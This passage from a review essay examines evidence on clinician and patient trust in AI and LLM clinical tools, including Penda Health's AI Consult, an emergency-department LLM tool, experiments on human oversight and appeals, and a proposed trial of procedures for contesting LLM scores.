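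Some evidence also shows how often clinicians ask for scores when they don't have to. In September 2024, Penda Health added a "How's my documentation?" option, which rates the clinician's notes, to AI Consult, its tool for clinics in Kenya. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that clinicians used only this option in 200 of the 20,085 visits where they consulted the tool that month, or 1%. They may not have wanted a rating, but they may also have lacked time for one or not yet noticed the new option. Clinicians also have more use for treatment advice than for a rating of their notes while a patient is in the room.

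### Clinicians who use a tool's output

Penda's clinicians used the rest of the tool far more at the end of the study than at the beginning. Obong'o and colleagues analysed 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, when clinicians still had to click a button to get advice. The share of visits in which they did so rose from 4% to 47%. This is a loose measure of reliance, because a clinician can ask for advice and then ignore it.

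The researchers also spoke to 42 staff members, most of them clinical officers. Seven described early scepticism or fear, including fear that the tool would replace them. They said their confidence grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool. Obong'o and colleagues think this change in attitude probably explains the rise in use. That is plausible, but all the clinics received the tool, so the study has no comparison group without the training. Use might have grown anyway as clinicians saw their colleagues using the tool.

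Clinicians could also give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They rated 31% of the answers, and only 0.5% of those ratings were negative. But physicians who reviewed a sample of consultations from July to September of the same year judged 7.8% of the tool's advice potentially harmful.

The two samples aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers looked only at the most detailed type of advice and clinicians left more than two-thirds of all answers unrated, perhaps including the ones they liked least. Still, a hospital that treated the thumbs ratings as evidence of safety would be badly misled. Clinicians would also have had little reason to give a thumbs down to harmful advice that agreed with their own plan.

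High stated trust also didn't mean that clinicians always acted on the tool's output. In the later trial of AI Consult, where red alerts appeared automatically, clinicians often declined sound advice. In the earlier interviews, some said they used the tool only for complex or unclear cases. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians won't use a tool they have to ask for help, which is why Penda made the alerts automatic. But automatic alerts also reach clinicians who have good reason to be confident, and they may learn to ignore them.

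In an emergency department, by contrast, doctors' use of an LLM tool fell. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested SHAKED, a tool that combines several LLMs. Over four weeks, the researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet the share of cases in which doctors used the tool fell from 68% to 30% (results summarised in Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*).

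Doctors also used it less as their shifts went on. Each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. To see how quickly that adds up, suppose a doctor opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the odds fall by the same proportion every hour, then after four hours they are

1.5 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40

which means that she opens it for about 29% of patients. After eight hours the figure is about 10%.

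Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue and says that clinicians abandon non-essential software when the department fills up. Fatigue is a reasonable guess, but the researchers didn't assign working hours at random. Later in a shift, a doctor may have different patients or be finishing cases for which she has already consulted the tool. The decline over the four weeks could partly reflect the novelty wearing off. Frequent errors are an unlikely cause, since reviewers found so few. The odds of doctors using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have kept it for cases where they thought it was worth the effort.

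Neither study measured oversight directly, but both are relevant to it. If doctors stop opening a tool meant to help them, they may also stop checking scores meant to help someone else, especially near the end of a shift. Penda's clinicians had months of support. Nine of those interviewed thought the tool could lengthen consultations, but 13 said it saved them time they would have spent seeking a second opinion from a colleague. Checking scores usually doesn't save the reviewer time in this way.

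Surveys of attitudes add less, because many respondents have never worked with the tools they are judging. Wagner and Schwind (2025), in *Investigating psychotherapists' attitudes towards artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, surveyed 181 licensed therapists in Germany. Those who thought AI would be useful for diagnosis and treatment plans viewed it more positively. The researchers had emailed 2,607 addresses, and with so few responses, therapists with strong opinions may be overrepresented. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* divides medical professionals into enthusiastic, pragmatic and cautious groups by their stated confidence in AI triage. Even the enthusiasts worried about how AI would affect doctors' empathy towards patients. Neither survey can show how people would react to a wrong score.

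### Patients and the public

Patients rarely see an LLM score, so most research on them instead examines what they think of doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. They randomly varied one detail, so that the advertisement either didn't mention AI or said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

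| Average rating (1 to 5) | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every rating was significantly lower when the advertisement mentioned AI, even for paperwork. Each person saw a randomly assigned advertisement, so the effect is causal, but it is small and applies to stated trust in a stranger. The participants had no medical problem and no real appointment to make.

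People may react differently to a doctor they know. In focus groups described in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of their own doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and some saw it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. Long relationships contributed to this trust. The two results are compatible, since an advertisement gives people little else to judge a doctor by. But the focus group participants were predicting their own reactions, while Reis and colleagues compared the reactions of separate groups who didn't know what the others had seen. A patient in crisis who is meeting a clinician for the first time to write a safety plan is in some ways more like the person reading the advertisement.

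Telling patients that a human is involved may not be enough to reassure them about AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 participants saw identical medical advice and were told it came from a human physician, from AI, or from both. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, even alongside a physician. They were also less willing to follow it.

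The experiments are strong evidence that adding a human doesn't remove people's reservations about AI, but they don't show that the human made no difference. The label "human + AI" could also describe either a physician who checks every word or one who just presses "send", so the experiments don't test a promise such as "a nurse will examine you before anyone uses this score".

Older research suggests that it matters who has the final say. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes a survey by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a health care provider. Their willingness to choose AI depended on who would make the final treatment decision. Signing up is closer to reliance than a rating on a scale, but the survey predates today's LLMs, and people's expectations of AI may have changed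 since.

### Testing explanation, oversight and appeal separately

Systems with human oversight often also offer explanations and a way to appeal, so it is hard to tell which of these people value. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) separated the three in an experiment with 267 participants. The experiment concerned bank loans, so its results apply to clinical scores only by analogy.

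Each participant read about Kim, who had applied online for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. The bank's software had rejected the application. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained how it had weighed Kim's details and what would have led to approval. They also varied whether a bank employee oversaw decisions in which the software had low confidence. Depending on the version, Kim had no right to appeal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could get a completely new decision from a different person.

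Participants then rated two kinds of fairness on a scale from −3 to 3: informational fairness, which concerns what the bank told Kim, and procedural fairness, which concerns how it made the decision. Explanations caused higher ratings of informational fairness, and a right to appeal caused higher ratings of procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. In a further analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one.

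The result for appeals needs careful interpretation because procedural fairness was the average of seven questions, one of which asked whether Kim could have the decision corrected. Participants who had just read that Kim could appeal naturally gave higher answers to that question, and the appeal made the most difference there. Other questions asked whether Kim had a voice in the process and any influence over the outcome.

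| Average rating (−3 to 3) | No appeal | Objection to the same system | New human decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

The appeal improved both ratings but left them negative. Participants seem to have thought that letting Kim object after the bank's rejection didn't give Kim a part in the decision. They rated the two kinds of appeal about the same overall, though they considered a new decision by a human more ethical.

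Oversight may have failed to improve these ratings because the employee saw only cases in which the software was unsure, so participants had no particular reason to think that anyone had looked at Kim's application. A clinic that sends only exceptional scores to a reviewer uses the same arrangement. In their comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, while 47 valued the speed of a process without it. Some also thought software would treat applicants more consistently than people would.

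A later experiment by some of the same researchers had a different result. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with AI was more able and more benevolent than AI alone. Those who saw the decision-maker as more able and honest also tended to consider the process fairer. The researchers randomly assigned the type of decision-maker, so it caused the differences in perceived ability and benevolence. The link from those perceptions to fairness is less certain because the perceptions themselves could not be randomly assigned.

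Yurrita and colleagues also review earlier studies of human involvement, whose results disagree. One found no benefit even when a human supervised every decision. Another, by Nagtegaal, found that people could consider a process fairer when a human evaluated the algorithm's output as advice. The results may differ because people value a human who makes the decision more than one who watches a machine make it. If this is also true in health care, which is still an untested guess, patients may be more reassured by a nurse who examines them and then looks at the triage score than by a quality team that audits scores they will never see.

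People may also need more than the option to appeal. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), people affected by public-sector AI decisions asked for help understanding them, support in contesting them, and a clear account of who was responsible. The loan experiment offered Kim an appeal but didn't test any help with making one, which could be part of why participants still thought Kim lacked a voice.

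### Why oversight might change trust

If oversight increases trust, one reason may be that people feel reassured when they know a human is involved. The rental experiment supports this explanation, but the loan experiment doesn't, and the experiments on medical advice show that some reservations remain whenever AI is involved. Reassurance is also not evidence of safety. A patient may feel better because a nurse is supposed to review every triage score, even if she confirms nearly all of them without checking.

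Oversight could also lower trust by exposing errors. A clinician who sees her colleagues correct half of the safety plan rater's low scores will probably, and rightly, trust the next low score less. Penda's staff kept using AI Consult even though some had noticed that it recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or called a cough syrup an antibiotic. Knowing about particular errors may have helped them decide when to ignore it. But the interviews didn't test their judgement, and the almost unanimous thumbs-up ratings suggest that they missed many errors.

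The best evidence that information about errors can help clinicians calibrate their trust comes from the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, in which physicians who saw accuracy ratings next to the recommendations made better diagnoses. The ratings caused the improvement, though the physicians were working on written cases with planted errors. The ratings also showed physicians where the tool was likely to be wrong. Telling them only that someone else was checking it could have the opposite effect, because a clinician who believes a supervisor will catch any error has less reason to look for one.

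Some apparent loss of trust may be a reaction to extra work. In the Black Book poll, 63% of nurses said AI had added new tasks without removing old ones, and 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. TechTarget also reports that 58% spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. Oversight creates this kind of work. A nurse who stops overriding a score because each override requires a form may not trust the score any more than she did before. Her manager could take the drop in overrides as growing confidence in the tool.

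A clinic that wants to know whether distrust or workload is the problem can make scores easier to check and see what clinicians do. If it halves the time a review takes and clinicians check more scores, lack of time was probably part of the problem. If nothing changes, they may see no point in checking, or fear what will happen if they disagree.

The least comfortable explanation is that oversight protects the organisation from blame. A hospital can point to a reviewer or an appeal form even if neither ever changes a score. The loan experiment shows how well this could work. Participants considered the process fairer simply because they had read that Kim could appeal. Nobody in the experiment appealed or checked whether an appeal would succeed, so the ratings would have been the same if every appeal failed, as long as the description stayed the same.

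High ratings for fairness are therefore poor evidence that a contest procedure works. The nurses' answers suggest that staff may eventually notice when it doesn't. If managers treat a score as objective and fewer than half of staff say they feel safe overriding it, an official right to disagree is of little use. The poll can't show whether any hospital set up its oversight cynically, and a badly designed procedure may look much the same.

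### The missing trial

None of these studies tested a procedure for contesting LLM scores in live clinical work. The loan experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of an appeal, but it used an invented applicant, and the participants had nothing at stake. The counsellors discussed real ratings of their own mock sessions, but the study didn't compare counsellors who could contest those ratings with those who couldn't.

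A trial could start with the safety plan rater. Researchers would randomly assign clinics to show clinicians the scores either with or without a way to contest them. Randomising whole clinics would prevent clinicians who can contest scores from discussing them with colleagues in the same clinic who can't. Trained raters who didn't know the model's scores would also score every entry, so that the researchers could tell which of the model's low scores were wrong.

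The main outcome would be calibrated trust, measured by how often clinicians rewrote an entry after a correct low score and after a false one. Suppose they rewrite 60% of entries with false low scores, and being able to contest scores reduces this to 45%. The trial would need about 170 false low scores in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The group of clinics that writes 1,000 warning signs a month would produce about 187 false low scores. In practice, the trial would need several times the 170, because scores from the same clinician or clinic resemble one another.

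The researchers should also ask clinicians how fair they consider the procedure and compare the answers with the outcomes of their challenges. If clinicians whose valid challenges failed still rated the procedure as fair, the appeal would be making the scoring look fair without correcting its errors. The trial should count near-miss reports as well, because clinicians who feel watched may report fewer of their own mistakes while saying in a survey that they trust the scores.
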